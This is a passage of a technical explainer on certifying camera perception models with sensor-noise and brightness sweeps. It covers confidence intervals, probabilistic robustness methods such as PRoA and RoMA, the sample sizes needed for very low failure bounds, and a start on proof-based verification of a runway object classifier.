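# Certifying Perception Models by Sweeping Sensor Noise and Brightness: What the Results Support

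## What a noise and brightness sweep measures and what is claimed from it

A perception model is a trained model that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into output that another program can act on. An image classifier returns a label for the whole image. An object detector returns a box around each object it detects, with a label and a confidence score. Other models return distances. In a car, the control software brakes and steers based on these outputs, so a perception error can become a driving error. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of phantom braking after a false detection and failure to react to a real hazard.

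Perception models that do well on clear daylight images often do worse on dark or grainy ones, and anyone deploying a model will want to know how much worse. Photographing the same scenes under every combination of light and sensor noise takes a long time. Testers therefore usually run a sweep, in which they use software to add noise to existing images and change their brightness, repeating the test at many strengths.

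### How the sweep works

The tester needs labelled images that were not used to train the model. For example, a tester with an image classifier and 2,000 such photographs might choose five noise strengths (σ = 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08) and seven brightness changes (b = −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3). Combining each noise strength with each brightness change gives 35 settings. The stated range, for which the tester hopes to claim robustness, is σ from 0 to 0.08 and b from −0.3 to 0.3. These numbers are invented but not unusual.

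At each setting the software replaces every pixel value x with

x′ = clip(x + b + σn, 0, 1)

Here x is the value of one colour channel at one pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The shift b is the same everywhere in the image. The number n is drawn separately for each pixel and channel from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, because an image file cannot hold values outside that scale. A mid-grey pixel at 0.5, with b = −0.2, σ = 0.04 and n = 1.5, becomes 0.36. On the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files, σ = 0.04 is a typical error of about ten grey levels.

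Clipping removes some of the added noise, which the table of results doesn't show. A pixel at 0.8 brightened by 0.3 reaches 1.1, above the maximum of 1. With σ = 0.08, the noise brings it back below 1 only when n is under −1.25, which happens about one time in nine. The rest of the time, the pixel comes out pure white, with no noise. σ therefore overstates the noise in highlights at the bright end of the grid and in shadows at the dark end.

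The classifier labels all 2,000 altered images, and the tester counts how many labels are right. After 35 rounds and 70,000 classifications there is a table with an accuracy in every cell. A careful tester adds a confidence interval to each cell and names a pass threshold in advance, say 90%. (For a detector, "right" needs a further rule about how well the box must fit and how confident the model must be. Vassilev and colleagues, for instance, counted any detection with a score under 0.20 as no detection.)

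Some testers render their images instead of altering photographs. Vassilev and colleagues, working at NIST, the US standards institute, built scenes in the driving simulator CARLA and varied the weather and the height of the sun. A renderer recalculates the light for each scene, so a lower sun lengthens the shadows but leaves a lit headlamp bright, whereas a shift of b = −0.2 darkens the headlamp and the road by the same amount. However, the road, cars and signs in a rendered scene are also artificial. Vassilev and colleagues found the largest losses when fog or a low sun reduced the light, and they checked their findings qualitatively against recordings from a test vehicle. The two methods can also be combined. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) describes software that alters a simulator's images in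 real time while a model drives the simulated car. All of these methods yield simulated accuracy, meaning accuracy on images that no camera captured under the condition being tested.

### The ImageNet-C benchmark

Researchers were degrading test images well before the practice was standardised. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the standard by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich released the resulting 75 versions as a common test set, ImageNet-C, partly to stop researchers from picking the corruptions that suited their own method. They also asked researchers not to train on these corruptions.

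The formulas are in the benchmark's code and not in the paper. Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, a paper on a network design that resists noise, write out the noise formulas. YAMLE, a Python library with an adapted copy of the benchmark's code, has the brightness formula too. With c standing for the severity value:

- Gaussian noise: x′ = clip(x + ε, 0, 1), where ε is a normal draw with standard deviation c, independent for each pixel and channel. This is the sweep formula with b = 0 and σ = c.
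- Shot noise: x′ = clip(k/c, 0, 1), where k is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean c·x. A smaller c means fewer counts and a rougher image.
- Brightness: convert the image to hue, saturation and value (HSV), replace the value V with clip(V + c, 0, 1), and convert back.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation c | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
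| Shot noise, count scale c | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Brightness, amount c added to V | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise, images of 32 pixels or less | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Brightness, images of 32 pixels or less | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The benchmark's brightness change differs from the sweep's b. ImageNet-C raises V, the largest of a pixel's three colour values, while holding hue and saturation fixed, which multiplies all three values by the same factor. A red pixel with values (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) becomes roughly (0.8, 0.27, 0.27) when V rises by 0.2. Adding b = 0.2 to each channel gives (0.8, 0.4, 0.4), a paler red. The two changes agree only for grey pixels. ImageNet-C's brightness test only brightens images, and the benchmark never combines noise with a brightness change as the 35-setting grid does.

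Severity numbers are not comparable between versions either. Severity 5 noise for small images (c = 0.10) is weaker than severity 2 noise for large ones (c = 0.12). A report that a model "passed at severity 5" is therefore hard to interpret without the values of c and the image size.

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each model on each corruption by adding up its error rates over the five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, scores 76.7, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of clean images wrong. Its error rates averaged over severities, calculated from the AlexNet figures in the paper's appendix, are about 32% under the brightness corruption and about 71% under Gaussian noise.

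These results rank models but do not certify them. The paper sets no pass threshold and gives no confidence interval, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline could replace AlexNet. Even the ranking depends on the measure. They also computed how much accuracy each network loses relative to its own clean performance, and on that score ResNet-50 comes out at 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. The abstract says the work can show which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications, but such a comparison does not establish whether any of them is good enough.

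Later papers use the same method but choose their own strengths. *Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) uses a single noise strength of 0.08, the lowest level in ImageNet-C, and a single brightness increase of 0.5, the highest. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark on steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Lambertenghi and colleagues collected 38 types of perturbation from 20 sources and kept 32. They increased the strength of each one until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. Limiting the range to what a person can still make out is a sensible way to keep a test fair, but it doesn't establish how often a camera in service would encounter such an image.

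### One cell of the table and its interval

Suppose that at σ = 0.04 and b = −0.2 the classifier gets 1,860 of the 2,000 images right, an observed accuracy of 93.0%. A different 2,000 photographs from the same source would have given a slightly different count. The tester wants to know p, the accuracy over every photograph the source could supply, altered at the same setting.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a procedure whose ranges contain p in 95% of repeated samples. If a hundred testers each drew their own 2,000 images and computed an interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain p, but no tester could tell from the data alone whether theirs did. Saying that one particular interval contains p with probability 95% is a different claim, which requires a prior distribution for p that the procedure does not use.

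For counts of right and wrong answers the usual exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Let n be the number of images, k the number correct and α = 0.05. If the images are independent draws from the source, k follows a binomial distribution. The lower limit L is the accuracy at which a result as good as k, or better, would turn up with probability α/2. The upper limit U is the accuracy at which a result as poor as k, or poorer, would turn up with probability α/2:

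Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) · L^i · (1 − L)^(n−i) = α/2

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n−i) = α/2

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. The sums don't have to be solved directly, because L is the α/2 quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and U is the 1 − α/2 quantile of one with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Any statistics package can compute both. With k = 1,860 and n = 2,000, the interval runs from about 91.8% to 94.1%. If the true accuracy were 91.8%, a tester would see 1,860 or more correct answers in about one of every 40 samples.

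The textbook shortcut, the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 91.9% to 94.1% here, so the choice of method hardly matters in the middle of the table, but it does at the edges. If the model gets all 2,000 right, the shortcut returns an interval of zero width at 100%, as though failure were impossible. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit is 99.8%, which is consistent with a failure rate of nearly two in a thousand. Clopper–Pearson intervals are conservative, containing p in at least 95% of samples and usually in somewhat more.

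A model needs more correct images to pass if the tester applies the threshold to the interval's lower limit instead of the observed accuracy. With a threshold of 90%, a model that gets 1,815 images right (90.75%) passes on observed accuracy, but its lower limit is about 89.4%. For the lower limit to exceed 90%, the model needs at least 1,827 correct. A report should state which rule the tester used and that the tester chose it before seeing the results. The 35 intervals are also not independent, because every cell reuses the same 2,000 photographs.

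### Five claims

From a table like this, with every cell above the threshold, people go on to claim quite different things:

1. At each tested setting, the model's accuracy is what the table gives, within the interval.
2. Averaged over the stated range, under a stated distribution of noise and brightness, the accuracy is at least some given figure.
3. The model is correct at every value in the stated range, including the values between the settings.
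4. With a real camera in the corresponding conditions, the accuracy would be the same.
5. The whole system that relies on the model operates safely in those conditions.

Claim 1 is the measurement itself, and it holds for images like the 2,000 and for this particular formula. Claim 2 requires an average, and the weights for it are not in the table. Suppose the classifier scores 95% at 30 of the settings and 70% at the five darkest. The average is 91.4% with equal weights, but 82.5% for a camera that spends half its working hours at the darkest level. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions weighted by roughly their real-world frequency, yet their score weights all five severities equally, presumably because nobody knew the frequencies. If a tester states a distribution and samples from it, the result can be a proper bound. *Probabilistic Robustness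 Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) reports such guarantees for segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, under perturbations that include darkening. Each guarantee comes with a coverage (the share of random perturbations for which it holds) and a confidence.

Claim 3 needs careful wording because the example already refutes its literal reading, with 140 images wrong at a single setting. People usually mean that, for each image, the model's correct answer stays correct under every change in the range. A sweep does not fully test this, because it skips values between grid points, such as b = −0.25, and tries only one of a vast number of possible noise patterns per image at each setting. Hendrycks and Dietterich state that their benchmark measures average-case performance, which they contrast with worst-case performance under small perturbations, the subject of adversarial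 robustness.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) addresses the worst case. It sets a budget for the total noise in an image and derives a bound on the estimation error for every noisy image within that budget. Worst-case guarantees can also use sampling. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) describes running a randomised model on one image many times and putting Clopper–Pearson or similar limits on the average outputs. If the gap between the top class and the rest is wide enough, a theorem extends the result to every perturbation up to a certain size, at a stated confidence. An ordinary sweep uses the same interval but has no theorem to extend its result from the sampled noise to all perturbations of a given size.

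The first problem with claim 4 is the word "corresponding". Hendrycks and Dietterich say that Gaussian noise can appear in low light, Cohen and Gilmore attribute it to the sensor and amplifier, and *Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models* attributes it to image transmission. All three use the same formula. Any of these explanations may be fair, but the formula does not determine which physical condition σ = 0.04 represents, or whether a camera in that condition would produce independent errors at every pixel. A tester can avoid this question by changing the actual light. *TacEva* (2025), an evaluation framework for camera-based tactile sensors, does this with four light sources: a diffuse ceiling light, a wide side beam, a ring below the sensor and a narrow spot. It tests a model trained under the original lighting on images captured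 under each source. Four light sources make a much coarser grid than 35 settings, but the light and the camera are both real.

Claim 5 involves everything downstream of the model. Vassilev and colleagues consider a car approaching a stop sign. The stopping distance in metres is s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f), where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 48.29 km/h (30 mph) and a reaction time of one second, it is 25.84 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet (f = 0.25). The car can stop comfortably only if the models' average confidence in the sign reaches a threshold while the sign is still farther away than the stopping distance. Rain therefore nearly doubles the distance at which perception has to succeed, even if it leaves the images unchanged, and an accuracy table without distances does not show this. Vassilev and colleagues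 add that their threshold suits their own scenario and is not a universal safety benchmark. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to earlier studies in which offline tests of perception did not adequately reveal failures of the whole system.

Four groups in the field disagree about what a sweep is worth, largely because they disagree about these five claims. The first group counts a statistical bound over a stated range as a certificate. They accept claims 1 and 2, and regard the model as certified once the tester has sampled from the distribution named in claim 2. The second group thinks certification needs a proof. They accept claims 1 and 2 as test results but keep the word "certified" for claim 3, which spot checks at 35 settings cannot establish. The third group insists on real light and real cameras. They accept claims 1 and 2 for altered images only, and accept claim 4 only after a test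 on images captured in the conditions in question. The fourth group, people who build safety arguments, accepts claims 1 and 2 as one piece of evidence towards claim 5, alongside evidence about the camera, the surroundings and the rest of the system.

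## The view that a statistical bound over a stated range is a certificate

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) proposes certifying neural networks the way regulators certify jet engines, which are approved even though they sometimes fail. The engine's manufacturer computes the mean time between failures and uses that figure in a safety analysis of the whole engine system. For a neural network, the failures are errors caused by random perturbations of its input images, such as those from a scratched lens or a disturbed data link. A statistical certificate bounds the probability of such an error at a stated confidence level, provided the perturbations come from a stated distribution.

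People who hold this view do not see a statistical bound as a poor substitute for proof. Nobody chooses the noise in a dark photograph to fool the model, so they see little reason to judge the model by the most damaging noise pattern. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that worst-case robustness is too strict a requirement outside malicious settings, because some inputs close to a given image rarely occur and an error on one of them may be acceptable. They also thought it was too weak, because testers usually check it only around a few images picked ad hoc.

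Aviation has long worked with failure probabilities. Its guidance allows the most severe failures a small but nonzero probability, at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. Sampling is also practical because it needs only the model's outputs, so an outside body can test a proprietary model without seeing its code or weights. Each trial requires one run of the model, whatever the model's size. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the limit of exact verification at a few thousand neurons, far below the size of a modern perception model.

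### Probabilistic robustness

Let f be a classifier, x an image with correct label y, and T_θ an alteration with parameters θ. In the sweep, θ consists of the brightness shift b, the noise strength σ and the noise pattern. Let D be the distribution from which the tester draws θ. The probabilistic robustness of f at x is

PR(x) = P(f(T_θ(x)) = y), with θ drawn from D

Worst-case robustness instead requires f(T_θ(x)) = y for every θ in the stated range.

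Suppose the tester draws b uniformly from −0.3 to 0.3, and the model mislabels a certain image only when b is below −0.29. Its probabilistic robustness at that image is 59/60, or 98.3%, but it is not robust in the worst case. If a camera operated at b = −0.295 every night, the model would mislabel the image every time. Choosing a distribution D that matches operation is up to the people who build safety arguments.

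A certificate of this kind contains two probabilities. The tolerance, τ, is the highest failure rate the certificate permits. α is the chance that an unlucky sample leads the tester to certify a model whose failure rate is above τ. "At most 5% failures, with 99.99% confidence" means τ = 0.05 and α = 0.0001.

### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Testers can estimate a failure probability by drawing alterations at random and counting the errors, but if the model fails once in a hundred million draws, most will stop before seeing a failure. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted multi-level splitting, a technique from particle physics that estimates the probability of rare failures through a series of more common events.

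The technique needs a score s that shows how close an altered image is to failure. Webb and colleagues use the model's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the right one, so s is negative while the model is right and reaches zero when it fails. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Draw N altered images, say 10,000, and rank them by s.
2. Set a level L₁ that the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
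3. Copy the surviving 1,000 at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy through many small random changes, refusing any change that takes s below L₁. The copies spread out over the region above the level.
5. Set a new level that the top tenth of these reach, and repeat until the level is zero.

The failure probability is the product of the fractions that survived:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1))

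If eight rounds each keep a tenth of the samples and 30% of the last batch are failures, the estimated failure probability is 0.3 × 10⁻⁸, or three in a billion.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of the network's 500 properties can fail, and splitting found a failure for all 172. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed the eight rarest and took about three minutes per property, while splitting took about three seconds. On an image classifier with two million parameters, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work.

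### PRoA and changes to the whole image

Much of this literature studies small independent changes to each pixel, which do not include brightness shifts. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) presents a method for alterations of the whole image, including rotation, blur, and changes of brightness and contrast. The method counts a randomly drawn alteration as stable only if no class probability changes by as much as half the gap between the top two probabilities. The label cannot change under that condition, but it often stays the same under larger changes, so the count is conservative.

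To turn the count into a bound, PRoA uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality. In its ordinary form, the inequality takes n independent values between 0 and 1 and limits the chance that their average is off by more than ε, in either direction, to 2·exp(−2nε²). The tester must fix n in advance. The adaptive version lets the tester stop at any point, at the price of a wider margin:

ε = √[(0.6·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/α)/1.8) / n]

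PRoA certifies an image when the observed share of stable draws, minus a margin, is at least 1 − τ. After 10,000 draws with α = 0.0001, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 under the ordinary inequality. With τ = 5%, an image needs about 3,800 draws even if every draw is stable. An exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound would need 180, with the number of draws fixed in advance.

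Zhang and colleagues applied PRoA to 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten classes. They varied brightness and contrast by up to 30% either way. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 classifier scored 92.7% under random changes, and PRoA certified 84.1% of the images at α = 0.0001. In a grid search over the same range, the model classified 72.6% of the images correctly at every grid point. If both figures describe the same 1,000 images, at least 115 of them were certified even though the model fails on them at a known setting, which the 5% tolerance allows.

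### RoMA and gRoMA

Levy and Katz wanted to estimate rare failures from about a thousand draws. Their method, RoMA, fits a curve to the model's confidence scores and reads the failure probability off the tail:

1. Draw n random perturbations of one image, with no pixel value moving by more than a set amount. Most of their tests used n = 1,000 and a maximum change of 0.04.
2. Run the model on each and record the highest incorrect confidence, meaning the largest score for any label other than the one the model gave the original image.
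3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to the tails.
4. If they do not, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score h with (h^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln h when λ = 0. Software picks λ. Test again, and stop without a result if the scores fail again.
5. Compute the mean m and standard deviation s of the scores, and z = (t − m)/s, where t is a confidence threshold such as 60%, transformed in the same way if step 4 was needed. The robustness score is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

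In the worked example from Levy and Katz, 10,000 perturbations of one image gave scores with mean 0.499 and standard deviation 0.059. They report z = 1.741 and a robustness of 95.91%. (The rounded mean and deviation give z = 1.71 and 95.7%, a small difference.)

RoMA counts an error only when the model makes it with at least 60% confidence, so the 95.91% isn't an accuracy. The model's confidence scores add up to 1, so it chooses any wrong label that gets more than 0.5. With a mean of 0.499, this happens for about 49% of the perturbed images, which means the model changes its answer on at least about half of them. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low, which is a fair design choice. But the sweep's table would show this image at about 50%, and a reader who compared the two figures would be badly misled.

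Levy and Katz ran RoMA on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a VGG16 network. Only 1,282 images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. With it, RoMA gave a result for 90.48% of images, in 37 minutes. Average failure probability ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. Levy and Katz suggest that engineers could set a separate threshold for each category, with a stricter one for stop signs than for parking signs. The averages must exclude the images for which RoMA gave no result.

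Each RoMA score applies to one image, but Levy and Perl describe an extension, gRoMA, that covers a category. It draws images of the category at random, runs RoMA on those the model classifies correctly, averages the scores and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The margin is wide at ordinary sample sizes. With 1,000 images of cats and 99% confidence, the one-sided margin is 4.8 percentage points, so an average failure rate of 2.9% becomes a bound of 7.7%. The margin accounts for the random choice of images but not for error in the individual scores, which are estimated from a fitted curve.

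### Levy and Perl's proposal

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want regulators to adopt these tools. They point out that the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework both require evidence of safety, but neither sets a number for acceptable risk. They propose that a public authority first set the acceptable failure probability and the input domain, meaning the range of noise, glare or other variation over which the bound must hold. They compare this decision to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. The developer then runs gRoMA, and the model passes if the upper bound on its failure probability is no higher than the authority's figure. The developer must repeat the test after an update, and anyone else can repeat it with the same failure probability and input domain.

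The best part of the proposal is that it separates the value judgement from the measurement. This separation does not depend on RoMA, because any valid bound would work in the second stage.

As evidence that RoMA is accurate, Levy and Perl cite a comparison with exact counting, an algorithm that divides the input space into smaller and smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely failing. They mention ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons each, and report that RoMA came within 1% of the exact probability wherever exact counting finished. The comparison comes from *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025), by Levy, Ashrov and Katz, who also used small synthetic networks. On an ACAS Xu network with one of the standard safety properties, exact counting timed out after 24 hours, so there is no exact value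 to compare with the 97.21% that RoMA returned in 616 seconds. Agreement within 1% is also a weak test for aviation, since an error of 0.01 is ten million times the target of 10⁻⁹.

Levy and Perl then work through an automatic emergency braking system. They take 10⁻⁹ per operating hour as the target and divide it among three sources of failure: glare, scratches on the lens, and Gaussian noise from an ageing sensor. Each source has a weight ω for how often the car meets it, and the total must satisfy

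Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | source i) ≤ 10⁻⁹

Noise gets ω = 1 because it is always present. The developer would sample images of pedestrians, run gRoMA for each source and compare the result with the budget.

No real system went through these steps. The case study contains no images, sample size or computed bound, and Levy and Perl call it a structured proof of concept, with validation on a deployed system left for later. The units also differ, because the target is per hour and RoMA's probability is per perturbed image. A camera taking 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every mislabelled image led to a failure, the probability per image would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴ to meet the target. Braking systems can combine many images before they act, which would relax the requirement, but someone has to model how errors in successive images add up.

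The precedent fits engines better than software. Levy and Perl themselves say that DO-178, the aviation standard for software, relies on a traceable development process and code inspection. They propose sampling because nobody can inspect a neural network that way. This is a reason to try sampling, but it doesn't show that aviation already accepts it.

### Recent measurements

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the most damaging perturbations they can find, usually improved both probabilistic and worst-case robustness, and in most cases beat methods designed for probabilistic robustness. It also lowered accuracy on clean images. These robustness gains may not carry over to brightness. In the PRoA experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had only 35.7%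 of its images certified under brightness and contrast changes, compared with 84.1% for the ordinary model.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tests classifiers that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. A ResNet-18 scored 90.68% on clean images. Its probabilistic robustness was 62.84% under brightness changes in one direction, 76.83% in the other, and 40.20% under motion blur. A larger network, ResNet-50, did little better under blur. These figures show that the models are fragile, but they do not give a bound over a stated range, because the paper does not state how large the brightness changes were.

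Two other 2026 papers do not use a normal curve. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add Gaussian noise of increasing strength, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and at each step report a level that the model's mean squared error stays below in 95% of noise draws. Their only image data are handwritten digits. The test set stays the same, so the 95% refers to new noise on the same images, not to new images.

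Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, certify individual images under six mild changes, including brightness and noise. They measure how far these changes move the model's raw scores on a set of calibration images. A new image is certified if its top label leads the other labels by more than nearly all of those movements. The chance that an image is certified and one of the six changes still flips its label is below a level the tester picks, and this held in all 84 of their runs. The guarantee requires calibration images from the same source as the images in service, and it covers only whether the label is stable, not whether it is correct.

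### How many trials a bound of 10⁻⁹ takes

If a model's failure probability is p, it survives n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim p ≤ 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, the tester needs a run of successes that a model with p = 10⁻⁹ would achieve at most 1% of the time:

(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which gives n ≥ ln(100) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion

If the model fails even one of those 4.6 billion trials, the tester must run more. The trials must also be independent, and reusing a few thousand photographs with fresh noise does not make them so.

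Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size for this target in advance, but they give no figure. In its one-sided form, the inequality limits the chance of underestimating a failure rate by ε or more to exp(−2nε²). To resolve a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images a second, 4.6 billion trials take 77 minutes and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ take about 73,000 years. Hoeffding's inequality requires the larger number because it allows for outcomes that vary as widely as possible, while the outcomes of trials that almost never fail hardly vary. In gRoMA, n is the number of images, so the developer would still need 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pedestrian photographs, even though fitting a curve reduces the number of perturbations needed for each one.

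Splitting reduces the work. Nine levels, each with a conditional probability of one tenth, reach 10⁻⁹. With the settings Webb and colleagues used for the collision network, 10,000 copies per level and 1,000 small moves per copy, this takes about 90 million runs of the model. In the ideal case, the estimate has a relative error of about 9%, and plain sampling would need about 120 billion runs to match it. The ideal case assumes that the copies at each level represent the whole region above that level. If the model also fails in a small region far from the early survivors, the copies may never reach it, and the estimate will then be too low with no sign of trouble. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that sampling between levels is imperfect, and they found larger bias for rarer failures at some settings. Splitting also produces an estimate without a guaranteed upper bound.

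Fitting a normal tail takes even fewer runs, about 1,000 per image, but relies on a stronger assumption. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the mean. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is typically only a little over three standard deviations above the mean, so everything beyond that is extrapolation. Even if the scores were exactly normal, uncertainty in the fitted mean and standard deviation would make the tail probability uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction.

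Confidence scores cannot be exactly normally distributed, because they stop at 0 and 1. Small departures from normality matter a great deal far into the tail. Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, looks almost the same as a normal curve, and a test on 1,000 draws will usually miss the difference. Yet it has nearly 400 times as much probability as the normal curve beyond six standard deviations. Passing the Anderson–Darling test is therefore decent evidence for a failure rate of 1% but very little evidence for one of 10⁻⁹.

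Kalita and Singh's certificate assumes no particular curve, but certifying a lower failure level still requires more images. With n calibration images, the lowest level it can certify is 1/(n + 1), so 10⁻⁹ would take about a billion images.

### The reply

Levy and Perl discuss many of these weaknesses themselves. They accept that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and so certify an unsafe system, that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative, and that the certificate no longer holds when conditions move outside the stated domain. They argue that these limits define where a certificate applies and do not undermine it. When the scores fail the normality test, RoMA stops, and the developer can narrow the range until the scores pass or test every input if the input space is small enough. They add that the estimates can be accurate even without normality. In a test on typing errors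 in text, RoMA gave 94.44% and 93.94% where the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%, which is reassuring for failure rates of around 6%.

The two-stage scheme does not require a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. That figure applies to an aircraft function as a whole, and a car also relies on other sensors and on a driver or a fallback. If the authority allows the perception model a failure probability of one in a thousand, 4,603 trials without a failure are enough for 99% confidence. For one in a hundred, 459 are enough. Those are ordinary test sizes, and the exact binomial calculation requires only independent draws from the stated distribution, without a fitted curve or splitting.

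The image classifiers in these experiments fail far too often for the rare-event methods to matter. Trucks, the best category in Levy and Katz's results, have a failure rate of 0.61%, which is six million times 10⁻⁹. The ResNet-18 for bowel tissue fails more than a third of the time when brightness is shifted in the worse direction. A few hundred new images would be enough to show that its failure rate exceeds any threshold a regulator is likely to set.

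## The view that certification needs a proof for every value in the range

A provable certificate covers every perturbation in a defined set, including those no one tested. Some of the people who insist on one also work on statistical bounds. Guy Katz, for example, co-wrote both *RoMA* and *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024), which tries to prove a network's answers correct over whole ranges of brightness, contrast and noise. Elboher and colleagues report that the European aviation regulator EASA expects such proofs to become one accepted way of showing compliance, but considers current tools limited in the size of network they can handle.

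One argument against the sweep is that an average over images can hide what happens to each one. Suppose the classifier in the 35-setting example gets 93% of the 2,000 photographs right at every setting. It may get the same 140 wrong each time and the other 1,860 right throughout. But 140 errors at each of 35 settings make 4,900 errors, enough for it to get every photograph wrong at two or three settings. The table of accuracies would be the same in both cases. A tester who keeps the result for each image can tell them apart, but nobody can work out from the table what happens at brightness values the tester skipped.

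### Between two grid points

Define the margin of an image as the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The model is right while the margin is above zero. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 photographs share a dark background, and that for each of them the margin depends on the brightness shift b like this:

m(b) = 20·|b + 0.25| − 0.4

At b = −0.3 and b = −0.2 the margin is 0.6, and the model is right. At b = −0.25 the margin is −0.4, and the model mislabels all 300 photographs whenever b lies between −0.27 and −0.23. If it scores 93% at both −0.3 and −0.2 and nothing else changes, its accuracy at −0.25 is 78%. The numbers are invented, but an ordinary network can produce this V-shaped margin with two neurons. Most image networks use the function ReLU(t), which is t when t is positive and 0 otherwise, and two of these add up to the absolute value, since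 |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

A limit on how fast the margin can change would rule out such a dip. If the margin changes by at most K per unit of brightness (K is then a Lipschitz constant), and two settings a distance h apart have margins m₁ and m₂, every value between them satisfies

m(b) ≥ (m₁ + m₂ − K·h) / 2

In the example, K = 20 and h = 0.1, so the bound is (0.6 + 0.6 − 2)/2 = −0.4 and the tester cannot certify the gap. With K = 10, the bound would be 0.1, so the two correct answers would be enough to certify every value between them.

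K is hard to find. Measuring the slope at sampled points doesn't help, because the steepest part may lie between them. Multiplying the layers' maximum stretch factors gives a valid K, but for a network of 50 layers that each stretch their input by a factor of up to 1.5, the product is over 600 million. Researchers have therefore either searched the network exhaustively with a solver or changed the model so that its slope has a known limit.

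### The Airbus runway classifier

Elboher and colleagues used a solver on a prototype network that labels objects seen from a taxiing aircraft as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. Airbus does not plan to use the prototype as it stands. The images are greyscale crops from flight videos, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classifies 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%).

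For each correctly labelled image x with label y, the solver, a program called Marabou, receives a question of this form:

Is there a b with −β ≤ b ≤ β such that the network's label for x + b is not y?

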